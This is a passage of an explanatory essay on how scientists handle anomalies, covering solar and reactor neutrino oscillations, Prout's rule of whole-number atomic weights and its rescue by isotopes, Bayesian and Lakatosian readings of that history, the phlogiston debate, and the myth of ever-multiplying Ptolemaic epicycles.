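The most obvious possible error was counting neutrons that did not come from neutrino reactions, since traces of uranium and thorium in the detector also release neutrons. The team measured these traces by sampling the water and by detecting light from the radioactive decays, and the two methods agreed. They estimated 78 ± 12 background neutrons, against about 577 events from neutrinos splitting nuclei. If neutrinos did not change type, there should have been only about 200 such events. For background neutrons to account for the excess, there would have to have been almost six times as many as the team estimated.

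Combining all three reactions, Ahmad and colleagues found 3.41 ± 0.65 million neutrinos of the other types, which is 5.3 standard errors from zero. If neutrinos do not change type, the true number is zero under any model of the Sun. If they do change and the solar model is right to within about 15 per cent, the number should be about 3.2 ± 0.8 million. The measured value is about 800,000 times more probable under the second hypothesis. As with Uranus, assuming normally distributed errors overstates this Bayes factor, but it would remain large under more cautious assumptions.

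The match between SNO's total and the solar model's prediction is less exact than the figures 5.09 and 5 suggest, because the total was uncertain by about 12 per cent and the prediction by more. But the prediction came before SNO's measurement, and nobody had adjusted it to fit.

### Neutrinos from reactors

SNO had shown that neutrinos change type, but this did not by itself prove that they oscillate. The KamLAND experiment in Japan tested oscillation without using the Sun, by counting antineutrinos from nuclear reactors in Japan and neighbouring countries. The values of θ and Δm² that physicists had worked out from the solar data implied that some of these antineutrinos would also be missing. KamLAND's results, published in 2003, showed this shortfall. The prediction was novel because a fault in the solar model would give no reason to expect fewer antineutrinos from a reactor.

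The Jiangmen Underground Neutrino Observatory (JUNO) in southern China now makes the most precise measurements of this kind. It looks for the same double flash as Reines and Cowan did in 1956, in 20,000 tonnes of liquid 52.5 km from eight reactor cores. At that distance, most antineutrinos of typical energy should have changed type. Abusleme, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *First measurement of reactor neutrino oscillations at JUNO*, reported 47.9 antineutrinos a day after correcting for those the detector misses, against 150.9 expected without oscillation. With only 59 days of data, they measured both quantities 1.6 times more precisely than all earlier experiments combined. Adam, Ahola and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO*, improved on this with 207 days:

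| | JUNO, November 2025 | JUNO, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antineutrino candidates | 2,379 | 8,294 |
| sin²θ | 0.309 ± 0.009 | 0.304 ± 0.006 |
| Δm² (10⁻⁵ eV²) | 7.50 ± 0.12 | 7.39 ± 0.08 |

These reactor figures also explain why solar experiments at different energies had found different shortfalls. At high energies, matter in the Sun reduces the share of electron neutrinos to close to sin²θ, or about 0.30, and SNO's two counts give a share of 1.76/5.09, or 0.35 ± 0.05. At low energies, matter has little effect, and the 1969 formula gives an average share of 0.55 to 0.60.

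Measurements of neutrinos from the Sun and from reactors differ by about 1.5 standard deviations, and JUNO's first result did not remove the difference, the Chinese broadcaster CCTV reported in *江门中微子实验首个物理成果在《自然》发表* (2026). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13 per cent of the time, so it is weak evidence that anything is missing from the theory.

Physicists also don't yet know the order of the three neutrino masses. Adam and colleagues combined JUNO's data with those of other experiments and found a Bayes factor of about 10 in favour of the "normal" order, in which the third state is the heaviest.

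Astronomers can now use neutrinos to study the Sun, as Davis and Bahcall had hoped. They infer the temperature of the core to within about 0.7 per cent from the number of boron-8 neutrinos, according to Cabrera and colleagues. This rules out the 5 per cent error that once seemed the most likely explanation for the missing neutrinos.

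## How was Prout's rule of whole-number atomic weights rescued after a century?

Chemists took almost a century to solve a puzzle about atomic weights, compared with the roughly thirty years physicists took to find the false assumption behind the missing solar neutrinos. An element's atomic weight is the weight of its atoms relative to those of a standard element. In 1815 the English physician William Prout published figures implying that every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. A year later he suggested that this was because hydrogen might be the original matter of which all the other elements consist. The rule fitted many elements well, but careful measurements of chlorine kept giving about 35.5.

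### Prout's own figures

Prout worked largely from the densities of gases, assuming that equal volumes of most gases contain equal numbers of particles. The table compares the densities he took from other chemists, as listed in Le Moyne College's *Prout's hypothesis*, with his adjusted values.

| Gas | Measured density (air = 1) | Multiple of hydrogen | Prout's density | Multiple of hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
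| Hydrogen | 0.073 | 1 | 0.0694 | 1 |
| Nitrogen | 0.969 | 13.3 | 0.9722 | 14 |
| Oxygen | 1.104 | 15.1 | 1.1111 | 16 |
| Chlorine | 2.483 | 34.0 | 2.5 | 36 |

Prout had a good reason to change the figure for hydrogen. The gas is so light that chemists could hardly weigh it, so he calculated its density from that of ammonia, and later measurements proved him right. He had less reason to change chlorine's. He had raised the densities of oxygen and nitrogen slightly because he believed, wrongly, that air is a chemical compound of the two. He then raised the density of hydrochloric acid gas by a similar proportion and used the result to calculate the density of chlorine.

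According to the editor's notes in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, data like Prout's could prove little, because a 1 per cent error in one of his experiments would have put the atomic weight of potassium anywhere between 39 and 41. Thomas Thomson, who edited the journal that printed Prout's papers, published his own results in support of the rule. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading analyst of the day, replied that the kindest thing Thomson's contemporaries could do was to forget his analyses.

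### Smaller and smaller units

Prout's supporters blamed the remaining fractions on impure samples and crude methods. This explanation was testable, because purer chemicals and better balances should have brought the figures closer to whole numbers. That happened with carbon and oxygen, according to Stas's *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights*, but not with chlorine, which Charles Marignac of Geneva put at about 35.5 in 1843. Marignac suggested that the true unit was half a hydrogen atom, and in 1857 the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas allowed quarters as well.

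Each change made the rule easier to satisfy. A number picked at random lies on average 0.25 from the nearest whole number, 0.125 from the nearest half and about 0.06 from the nearest quarter.

The Belgian chemist Jean Stas spent years testing Prout's principle. He wrote that he began with "an almost absolute confidence" in it. In 1860 he published twelve series of measurements. In one, 100 parts of silver corresponded to between 69.099 and 69.107 parts of potassium chloride, but the rule required 68.981. That gap is about fifteen times the spread of his results. Marignac's tabulated figures in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights by J. S. Stas* show a gap of at least about twice the spread in every series, even with chlorine set at 35.5.

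| Element | Stas's atomic weight | Nearest multiple of a half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 107.943 | 108 | −0.057 |
| Chlorine | 35.46 | 35.5 | −0.04 |
| Potassium | 39.13 | 39 | +0.13 |
| Sodium | 23.05 | 23 | +0.05 |
| Nitrogen | 14.04 | 14 | +0.04 |
| Sulphur | 16.037 | 16 | +0.037 |
| Lead | 103.453 | 103.5 | −0.047 |

(The figures for sulphur and lead are about half the modern ones, because chemists then set oxygen at 8 instead of 16.)

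Stas concluded that Prout's law was "a pure illusion", with or without Dumas's changes. Many accepted this, and Merz (1906) still wrote in *The Atomic View of Nature* that Stas's measurements had disproved the hypothesis.

Marignac was more cautious. He trusted Stas's experiments. His own rougher ones had given nearly the same weights, so he expected that no further purification would bring the figures closer to the rule. But he wasn't sure that compounds contain their elements in exactly the proportions of the atomic weights. He had found, for instance, that sulphuric acid is stable only with about 1 per cent of extra water. He also thought the weights were too close to Prout's numbers to be so by accident.

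He had a point, because seven numbers picked at random would lie this close to multiples of a half only about once in 200 tries. These odds make his case look stronger than it was, since Stas had chosen elements that chemists believed to obey the rule, and Marignac had chosen the half unit to suit chlorine. With Dumas's quarter unit, the average difference of 0.056 is about what chance would give. Marignac remarked that the common unit might even be a thousandth of a hydrogen atom, but any figures Stas obtained would have fitted a unit that small.

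In 1886 the English chemist William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights are averages over atoms of different weights. Lakatos describes this in his chapter of *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). Crookes also proposed ways such atoms might be sorted, but these turned out to be false. James Clerk Maxwell had already argued in 1871 that hydrogen, at least, could not be a mixture, because chemists could otherwise separate the heavier molecules from the lighter ones. Hydrogen is in fact a mixture, but only about one atom in 6,400 is the heavy kind found in SNO's heavy water.

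### Lead from different ores

The answer came from the study of radioactivity. By about 1910 chemists knew of radioactive substances that decayed at different rates but that no chemical process could separate. Frederick Soddy concluded that such inseparable substances were atoms of the same element with different weights, and in 1913 he named them isotopes.

Lead offered a test. Uranium and thorium both turn into lead by emitting alpha particles, which have a weight of 4. Uranium emits eight of them on the way and thorium six:

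from uranium: 238 − 8 × 4 = 206

from thorium: 232 − 6 × 4 = 208

Ordinary lead has an atomic weight of 207.2. From 1914 several chemists, among them Theodore Richards at Harvard and Otto Hönigschmid in Vienna, found that lead from uranium ores is lighter. The purest samples measured about 206.1, while lead from a thorium ore measured about 207.8. Predicting this difference was novel, since anyone who thought that all atoms of an element weigh the same had no reason to expect the atomic weight of lead to vary from mine to mine.

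Chlorine does not come from radioactive decay, so it needed a test of its own. In 1919 Francis Aston at Cambridge built a mass spectrograph, an instrument that bends beams of charged atoms with electric and magnetic fields, so that atoms of different mass strike a photographic plate in different places. Chlorine gave lines at 35 and 37 and none at 35.5. About 75.8 per cent of chlorine atoms are of the lighter kind, which gives an average of

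0.758 × 35 + 0.242 × 37 = 35.48

The average alone is weak evidence, because some mixture of atoms with masses 35 and 37 would fit any weight in between. Aston's two lines are much stronger evidence, and he went on to find nearly whole-number masses for one element after another. Chemists like Stas had measured atomic weights very precisely, and Soddy later compared those weights to "the average weight of a collection of bottles", some full and some more or less empty.

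### A rescue or a replacement?

Prout's rule was still not true as he stated it. Aston's masses are nearly whole numbers on a scale where oxygen is 16, but hydrogen is 1.008 on that scale. If hydrogen is the unit, as Prout wanted, chlorine-35 weighs 34.70 and chlorine-37 weighs 36.68. Ordinary chlorine, at 35.17, is closer to a whole number than either isotope.

The reason is that a nucleus weighs less than its parts. An atom of chlorine-35 contains 17 protons, 17 electrons and 18 neutrons. Taken separately, as 17 hydrogen atoms and 18 free neutrons, they would weigh

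17 × 1.0078 + 18 × 1.0087 = 35.289

but the atom weighs 34.969. The missing 0.9 per cent corresponds to the energy that the particles give off when they bind together. Marignac had suggested something like this in 1860. He wondered whether a group of primordial atoms might not weigh exactly the sum of its members, though he said he attached no importance to the idea.

The discovery of isotopes resolved the rule's worst anomaly by overturning an auxiliary hypothesis, that all atoms of an element weigh the same. Physicists also changed the core theory by replacing hydrogen atoms with protons and neutrons as the building blocks. The whole number is now a count of these particles, not the exact weight. Stas was right that Prout's law is false, but the elements are not, as he concluded, separate entities with no simple relation by weight.

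### Dividing the blame with Bayes' rule

In 1989, the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach used Prout's rule to show how to divide the blame for a failed prediction using Bayes' theorem. Critical Rationalism's *The Duhem Problem* (2018) reports their example. Chemists of Prout's time had measured chlorine's atomic weight at 35.83, but the rule required 36. Howson and Urbach supposed that these chemists gave the rule a probability of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements a probability of 0.6. Howson and Urbach treated the two as independent.

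They also needed the probability of the result 35.83 in each case. If the rule is true and the measurements are accurate, it is 0. If the rule is false, chlorine might have any weight between 35 and 36, so the chance of this value, to two decimal places, is about 0.01. If the rule is true but the measurements are poor, values near 36 are somewhat more likely than others, so 0.02 is reasonable.

| Case | Prior | Probability of 35.83 | Product | Probability afterwards |
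|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule true, measurements accurate | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule true, measurements inaccurate | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
| Rule false, measurements accurate | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| Rule false, measurements inaccurate | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.0082. The probability of the rule falls only from 0.9 to 0.878, while the probability that the measurements are accurate falls from 0.6 to 0.073, so the conflict between them counts almost entirely against the measurements.

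With these likelihoods, the Bayes factor for the rule against its denial is 2 × (1 − a), where a is the prior probability that the measurements are accurate. At a = 0.6 it is 0.8, so the anomaly hardly matters. If a is below one half, the failed prediction even raises the probability of the rule. Other priors give very different results:

| Prior for the rule | Prior for accuracy | Rule afterwards | Accuracy afterwards |
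|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

Howson and Urbach gave the second row themselves, to show that their result doesn't depend on the exact figure of 0.9. The result holds up much less well when the measurements are more certain to be accurate, as they were after Stas.

Critical Rationalism objects that a prior of 0.9 for Prout's rule was too high even for the early years, since chemists on the Continent had always been sceptical. It adds that Prout's supporters believed in whole numbers because of measurements made with the same techniques as those used for chlorine, or similar ones, so they could not distrust those techniques for chlorine and keep their full confidence in the rule. This second objection is serious because it means that the priors for the rule and for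 the reliability of the techniques were not independent.

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects to the whole approach. Swapping the probabilities moves the blame to the other hypothesis, as in the fourth row of the table, and the calculation doesn't determine which numbers to start from. Her main example is Jon Dorling's, which Howson and Urbach had followed. Dorling considered a mismatch between Newton's theory and the observed acceleration of the Moon, and used the same priors, 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the assumption that tidal friction has no noticeable effect. Newton's theory stayed at about 0.9 and the assumption fell to 0.003. That was the right result, because the tides do matter. For chlorine, the correct case turned out to be the last one in the first table (0.049). The exact rule is false, and 35.83 was also a poor measurement, though better ones moved away from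 36. Similar arithmetic therefore supported a true theory and a false one equally well, though this does not make the chemists' beliefs unreasonable.

Mayo would ask instead whether the auxiliary hypothesis had passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. In 1815 the assumption that the measurements were accurate had not passed such a test, so the anomaly gave no good reason to blame either the rule or the measurements. By 1860 Stas had checked his results by several methods and with differently prepared samples, and large measurement errors were no longer believable. On this view, either the rule or some untested assumption was false, and nobody had yet tested the assumption that all atoms of an element weigh the same. This seems to describe the position in 1860 better than any single probability does, and it is close to what Marignac wrote at the time.

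### Lakatos's version

Lakatos presented Prout's rule as a research programme that made progress "in an ocean of anomalies". In his account, Prout knew that many elements did not fit the rule and blamed impure samples, and his followers set out to overthrow the analytical chemistry of their day. According to a footnote in Lakatos and Musgrave, however, this is "rational reconstruction rather than actual history", and Prout denied there were any anomalies and gave chlorine's atomic weight as exactly 36.

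Lakatos also simplifies other details of the historical record. He says Stas concluded that Prout's theory was "without foundations", but Stas uses similar words when discussing whether hydrogen's own weight is exactly 1, though his verdict on the rule as a whole was just as harsh. Lakatos quotes Marignac's doubts about experimental methods as a sign that the programme's progress still encouraged chemists, but omits Marignac's expectation that better experiments would bring no closer agreement.

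These changes matter because Lakatos used history as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he counted it in favour of a theory of scientific rationality if the theory could show the history of science to be largely rational. A history adjusted to fit the theory cannot give it much support, just as Prout's adjusted density for chlorine gave little support to his rule.

Lakatos also claimed that there was never a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. But by his own definitions, it was degenerating for about half a century. The half and quarter units only accommodated weights that were already known, and Crookes's bolder proposals failed. Lakatos called the eventual solution a side-result of progress in a distant programme. Marignac and Crookes had reason to keep the question open, but a chemist who gave up Prout's rule in 1860 and worked on something else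 would hardly have delayed the discovery of isotopes.

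## Did chemists really give phlogiston a negative weight?

Stas could test Prout's rule by weighing because chemists of his time agreed that a compound weighs as much as its ingredients. In the middle of the eighteenth century, chemists gave weight much less importance. Most then explained burning with phlogiston, a substance they thought escapes from anything that burns. But metals get heavier when they burn to a powder. Some of the theory's defenders responded by giving phlogiston a negative weight. Popular histories often repeat this story, but it has been exaggerated, like the one about Ptolemy's successors and their epicycles.

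### What phlogiston explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl took the word "phlogiston" from the Greek for "combustible". In his theory, oil, charcoal and sulphur burn because they contain phlogiston, which they release as they burn. A metal also contains phlogiston, and when heated in air it loses this and turns into a dull powder, which chemists called a calx. Rusting is a slower form of the same process. Smelting reverses it, because charcoal, which Stahl took to be nearly pure phlogiston, gives its phlogiston to the ore and turns the ore into metal.

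*The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) describes the experiments that made the phlogiston theory convincing. When tin melts, an ash forms on its surface. Stahl turned this ash back into tin by stirring in a little fat or resin. He also made sulphur by mixing sulphuric acid with powdered charcoal. Sulphur burns but the acid does not, so something inflammable seemed to have passed from the charcoal into the acid. The theory also explained why a flame dies in a closed vessel, by holding that air can take up only so much phlogiston.

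In modern terms, the fat and the charcoal remove oxygen from the ash and the acid. Stahl was right that burning, rusting and smelting are related, but he thought the fat and the charcoal were adding a substance when they were removing one.

### The extra weight

Burning 100 grams of lead produces about 108 grams of calx. Chemists knew of such gains before Stahl, and in 1772 the French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that metals in general gain weight when they become calxes. The core theory held that a metal loses phlogiston in this change. It implies that the calx should be lighter only if phlogiston has weight, the surrounding air does not distort the weighing, and nothing else enters the metal. Chemists differed over which of these assumptions to give up. Partington and McKie began the classic study of their answers in *Historical Studies on the Phlogiston Theory* (1937).

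Some chemists denied that phlogiston has ordinary weight. They adapted Aristotle's idea that fire naturally rises, and held that phlogiston makes any body containing it lighter. Venel proposed this in France around the 1750s, and Chardenon used it in 1764 to explain the weight of calces. Joseph Black taught it in Edinburgh for about fifteen years but had quietly dropped it by the early 1780s. Friedrich Gren revived it in Germany later that decade. Physicists were hostile. One critic told Chardenon that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation should be against him, and a physicist's objections led Gren to give up the idea in 1790.

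Guyton de Morveau instead proposed that phlogiston has ordinary weight but is lighter than the same volume of air, so it buoys up a metal in air as cork buoys up lead in water. In his illustration, attaching cork to the lead on one side of a balance adds matter, yet under water that side rises, and it takes 28 grains to restore the balance. Similarly, a metal that lost its phlogiston could seem heavier although it contained less matter.

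This effect is real but far too small to explain the calx's extra weight. Air can lift a body by no more than the weight of the air it displaces. A hundred grams of lead displaces about 9 cubic centimetres of air, which weighs 0.01 grams, but the calx is nearly 8 grams heavier than the lead. Guyton's idea also implied that the calx would weigh less than the metal in a vacuum, so it was easier to test than true negative weight. Blumenthal and Ladyman report that other chemists did not adopt it.

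The remaining possibility was that something heavier enters the metal as the phlogiston leaves. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated red lead, a calx of lead, and collected air and a little water from it. He concluded that these accounted for the calx's extra weight. Pierre-Joseph Macquer, who had written the leading textbook, accepted by 1778 that metals absorb air. Richard Kirwan and Henry Cavendish, two of the ablest later defenders of phlogiston, also accepted that metals take in something heavier as they lose it.

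Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, says that few people believed in negative weight. A historian quoted in *phlogiston might have negative weight* says the more popular view was that something else enters the metal. Black's students heard about negative weight for years, so it was more than an oddity, but it was never the usual defence. Retellings are also unreliable about who said what. Keith, in *phlogiston may sometimes possess the power of levity*, quotes a popular history of 1934 in which Johann Becher says of "my phlogiston" that "it weighs less than nothing", but the first person to use the noun was Stahl, who built on Becher's work.

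### Phlogiston as a gas

In 1766 Cavendish dissolved metals in dilute acid and collected a gas he called inflammable air, now known as hydrogen. He thought it formed from the metals' phlogiston, and in 1782 Kirwan argued that the gas was phlogiston itself. If so, it should turn a calx into metal without charcoal.

Priestley reported the test in 1783. He put red lead in a vessel of inflammable air standing over water and heated it with a large burning lens. Metallic lead appeared, and almost all the gas vanished. He wrote that he could not doubt that the calx was absorbing something from the air, and that this must be phlogiston. The philosopher Alan Musgrave, who applied Lakatos's standard to the case, counts the result, which confirmed a bold prediction, as a striking success for the phlogiston programme.

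Weighing shows that Priestley's explanation was still wrong. If red lead simply absorbed the gas, 100 grams of it would take up 1.2 grams and become 101.2 grams of metal. It actually yields 90.7 grams of metal and 10.5 grams of water. Priestley missed the water because he did the experiment over water.

### Lavoisier's balance

The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier had shown by 1774 that when a metal turns into a calx in a closed vessel, it gains about as much weight as the air loses. He found further evidence in the calx of mercury, which turns back into mercury when heated alone, without charcoal to supply phlogiston. In the process it gives off the gas that Priestley called dephlogisticated air and Lavoisier later named oxygen. Lavoisier concluded that a calx is a metal combined with oxygen.

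Lavoisier could not explain inflammable air (hydrogen) until 1783, when he learned that Cavendish had exploded it with oxygen and obtained water. He then proposed that water is a compound of the two gases. In Priestley's experiment, hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the red lead to form water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury and found the water.

*Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) describes a large public demonstration that Lavoisier staged in 1785. He passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron. The iron took up oxygen, and hydrogen came out at the other end. The weight the barrel gained and the weight of the hydrogen added up to the weight of the missing water. Lavoisier announced that a pound of water contains 0.13133727 pounds of hydrogen. The modern figure is 0.112, so critics were right to doubt his precision, but the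 method was sound.

How much did this prove? Cavendish changed the phlogiston theory in 1784 to accommodate the new results:

| | Lavoisier | Cavendish |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammable air | hydrogen | water + phlogiston |
| Dephlogisticated air | oxygen | water − phlogiston |
| Water from exploding them | hydrogen + oxygen | water already in the two gases |
| Calx | metal + oxygen | metal − phlogiston + water |

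Suppose 2 grams of hydrogen and 16 grams of oxygen make 18 grams of water. If the phlogiston involved weighs p grams, then in Cavendish's account the hydrogen contains 2 − p grams of water, and the oxygen is 16 + p grams of water that has lost p grams of phlogiston. The water adds up to 18 grams whatever p is. Cavendish could therefore explain every such weighing, and he wrote that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" which opinion was true. But these weighings didn't support his account either, because they fit any weight of phlogiston.

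Blumenthal and Ladyman argue that Cavendish's theory was also inconsistent. In his account of calces, removing phlogiston amounts to adding oxygen and removing water. In his account of acids, it amounts to adding oxygen, water or both, depending on the substance. They also claim that he would have had to abandon the theory if he had weighed the ingredients and products of his experiments on acids. The charge of inconsistency has some merit, but the claim about weighing seems too strong, since the water he supposed was formed could account for the difference in weight there too.

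Kirwan's version was easier to test. He thought that calces contain fixed air (carbon dioxide) and that fixed air consists of inflammable air and oxygen. In 1791 he admitted that he knew of no clear experiment in which those two gases formed fixed air, and he gave up phlogiston.

According to Kusch, the dispute in Germany centred on mercury calx. Several defenders of phlogiston claimed in 1790 and 1791 that freshly made calx gives off no oxygen, and that Lavoisier's samples had absorbed water from the air. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt heated fresh calx repeatedly in front of more than a dozen witnesses, using some samples that his opponents had sent him. The oxygen released weighed as much as the calx had lost. Most of his opponents objected at first, but their resistance collapsed within months.

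### Weightless heat and missing oxygen

Lavoisier himself relied on a substance without measurable weight, a fluid of heat that he called caloric and put in his table of elements. In his theory, oxygen gas consists of an oxygen base combined with caloric. When something burns, it combines with the base and releases the caloric, which explained the heat of fire. In his 1789 textbook, *The Elements of Chemistry*, Lavoisier allowed that the fluid might be hypothetical, but Chang points out that the opening chapter is about caloric.

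Lavoisier's theory implied that burning needs oxygen gas. Claude-Louis Berthollet, later a close ally of Lavoisier, objected that gunpowder burns without outside air. Gunpowder uses oxygen from its solid ingredients. Burning charcoal was another difficulty because it gives off a great deal of heat even though it produces a gas, which should keep its caloric.

Lavoisier also believed that oxygen makes acids acidic, and he formed its name from the Greek for "acid-former". Nobody could extract oxygen from muriatic acid (now called hydrochloric acid), so he supposed that better techniques would reveal it. He listed the acid's unknown remainder in his table as the "muriatic radical". This was a typical attempt to rescue a theory, but it failed. Humphry Davy later argued that the acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine. Lavoisier also guessed that boracic acid contains oxygen, and he was right.

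Lavoisier's theory that all acids contain oxygen had reasonable support when he proposed it. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, note that most acids known at the time did contain oxygen, and that when an element formed several acids, the one with more oxygen was stronger. By 1789 Berthollet had shown that prussic acid almost certainly contains none. He kept the rest of the new chemistry and proposed defining acids by how they react with bases. Chemists could likewise drop caloric and still hold that a calx is a metal combined with oxygen, but it was much harder to drop phlogiston from a phlogiston theory.

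### Was phlogiston dropped too soon?

Chang thinks philosophers have looked for a decisive reason to abandon phlogiston and found none. Lavoisier's theory required that burning hydrogen make an acid, and he tried repeatedly to produce one. He adopted his account of water only after Cavendish had produced water, so the account began as an ad hoc change. Its best later predictions, such as that iron and steam would give hydrogen, also followed from Cavendish's theory. Chang also lists chemists who continued to resist the new system or accepted only parts of it, and younger ones who attacked it around 1800. Johann Ritter, for example, argued that an electric current makes hydrogen by combining negative electricity with water, not by splitting the water. Phlogiston had a similar role in Cavendish's theory.

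In a 2012 book, Chang concluded that chemists should have kept both systems. Phlogiston might have led them sooner to the study of energy and to the electron. The comparison with electrons has some appeal because a metal gives up electrons when it rusts.

Kusch replies that there was no single phlogiston system to keep. Most of the early proposals linking phlogiston with electricity conflicted with what Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley meant by the word. He also questions the list of holdouts. Three of the chemists on it had died by 1786, and Berthollet, who is listed as undecided, wrote against phlogiston. Kusch cites a count for France in which 69 authors had publicly supported Lavoisier's main claims by the end of the 1790s and 6 went on resisting after 1789. He argues that, besides the experiments, chemists had good reason to trust Lavoisier's side because of its record and its skill in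 measurement.

Blumenthal and Ladyman object to the electrons. Chang defends Cavendish's formula for hydrogen, water plus phlogiston, by pointing to what happens at the negative wire when a current passes through water:

4H₂O + 4e⁻ → 2H₂ + 4OH⁻

Water and electrons do react to produce hydrogen, but Chang treats the OH⁻ as a by-product, although it makes up 94 per cent of the products by weight. This seems to be a decisive objection to reading Cavendish's formula as a statement of what hydrogen contains.

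Chang's case is stronger for 1784, when Cavendish's theory covered the main experiments about as well as Lavoisier's and a chemist could reasonably have worked on either. Blumenthal and Ladyman argue that the comparison came to favour Lavoisier overwhelmingly over the next seven years. His side built a common table of substances that others could test and correct, while the defenders of phlogiston produced rival theories that even other defenders rejected. Early in 1787, Kirwan told Guyton, who had by then joined Lavoisier, that Cavendish himself had renounced phlogiston.

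## Did Ptolemy's successors keep adding epicycles?

The tables astronomers used in 1500 were almost pure Ptolemy. This contradicts the popular story, in which medieval astronomers kept adding small circles to his system of the planets as their observations improved. By 1500 the system supposedly needed eighty circles, and Copernicus then got rid of most of them by putting the Sun at the centre. If this had happened, it would be a textbook case of a degenerating programme.

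Ptolemy set out his system in the *Almagest*, which he wrote in Alexandria around AD 150. His core theory was that the Earth rests at the centre of the universe while the heavenly bodies move round it in combinations of circles. His auxiliary hypotheses specified the number, sizes and speeds of those circles.

### How two circles make a planet go backward

Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars. About every 780 days, when it is opposite the Sun, it stops, moves westward for some weeks and then turns eastward again. Greek astronomers explained this "retrograde" motion with two circles. The planet goes round a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of the epicycle goes round a large one, the deferent. Both turn the same way, so the two motions add on the far side of the epicycle and oppose each other on the near side.

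*The Ptolemaic universe*, a chapter in a history of mathematical astronomy, gives Ptolemy's figures for Mars. If the deferent has a radius of 60, the epicycle has a radius of 39.5. The epicycle's centre goes round in 687 days, or 0.524° a day. The line from that centre to Mars stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun's average position, so it turns by 0.986° a day. When Mars is nearest the Earth, its two motions are:

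forward, with the epicycle's centre: 60 × 0.524 = 31.4

backward, round the epicycle: 39.5 × 0.986 = 38.9

The backward motion exceeds the forward motion by 7.5. Mars is then 60 − 39.5 = 20.5 from the Earth, so it appears to move backward by 7.5/20.5, or about 0.37° a day. On the far side it moves forward by 70.3/99.5, or about 0.71° a day. Both results are close to the real speeds.

The radius of Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars is 0.658 of the deferent's, and the radius of the Earth's orbit is 0.656 of that of Mars's. One can get from the Earth to Mars by taking the step from the Earth to the Sun and then the step from the Sun to Mars, or by taking the same two steps in the opposite order. Ptolemy took the longer step first, so his deferent corresponds to Mars's orbit and his epicycle to the Earth's. For Mercury and Venus, whose orbits are smaller than the Earth's, the deferent corresponds to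 the Earth's orbit and the epicycle to the planet's.

| Planet | Ptolemy's epicycle (deferent = 60) | Epicycle ÷ deferent | Smaller orbit ÷ larger orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 22.5 | 0.375 | 0.387 |
| Venus | 43.2 | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Mars | 39.5 | 0.658 | 0.656 |
| Jupiter | 11.5 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Saturn | 6.5 | 0.109 | 0.105 |

With the deferent centred on the Earth, a planet's backward loops would all be the same size and evenly spaced, but Mars's loops vary. Astronomers therefore moved the deferent's centre away from the Earth, making it an "eccentric" circle. *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?* (Díez, Recio and Carman, 2022) reports that this put the loops in the right places but gave them the wrong widths. Ptolemy then added the equant, a point on the opposite side of the deferent's centre from the Earth and equally far from it. The epicycle's centre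 changes speed along the deferent so that it turns at a constant rate as seen from the equant. For Mars, this removed errors of several degrees.

Earlier astronomers had assumed that heavenly bodies move round their circles at constant speed, and the equant broke that rule. It therefore counts as a rescue only if constant speed was not part of the core theory. Ptolemy apparently thought it was not, but many later astronomers disagreed.

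### Where the eighty circles came from

Whewell wrote in *Inductive Epoch of Hipparchus* (1858) that people usually regarded the theory of epicycles as tangled and arbitrary. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, cites a historian who traced the contrast between eighty circles and thirty-four to a short history of astronomy from 1898. The smaller number comes from Copernicus, who concluded an early sketch of his system by saying that thirty-four circles were enough. The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave a much higher count, saying that each planet had forty to sixty epicycles by the thirteenth century.

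The historian Thomas Kuhn used a version of the story to support his view that scientists replace a theory only after it has fallen into crisis. He wrote that astronomy's complexity had been growing much faster than its accuracy.

Gingerich checked this by recomputing the Alfonsine Tables, which scholars compiled for King Alfonso X of Castile in the thirteenth century and astronomers still used in 1500. For each outer planet he found one eccentric deferent, one equant and one epicycle, with almost all of Ptolemy's numbers. He then used the tables to calculate planetary positions for every day of three centuries, and these agreed closely with the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker of the early sixteenth century. If anyone had had a better system with more circles, Stoeffler would surely have used it. Astronomers also had little reason to add circles, since they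 recorded hardly any observations before 1450.

Copernicus's system was no simpler than Ptolemy's in its number of circles. For the motions of the Sun, Moon and planets along the zodiac, Gingerich counts 15 circles in Ptolemy's system and 18 in Copernicus's. Copernicus did not need the five large epicycles, because the Earth's own motion makes the planets seem to go backward. But he rejected the equant and replaced it with extra small circles. Ptolemy had also arrived at the number thirty-four, for the solid spheres in a physical version of his system.

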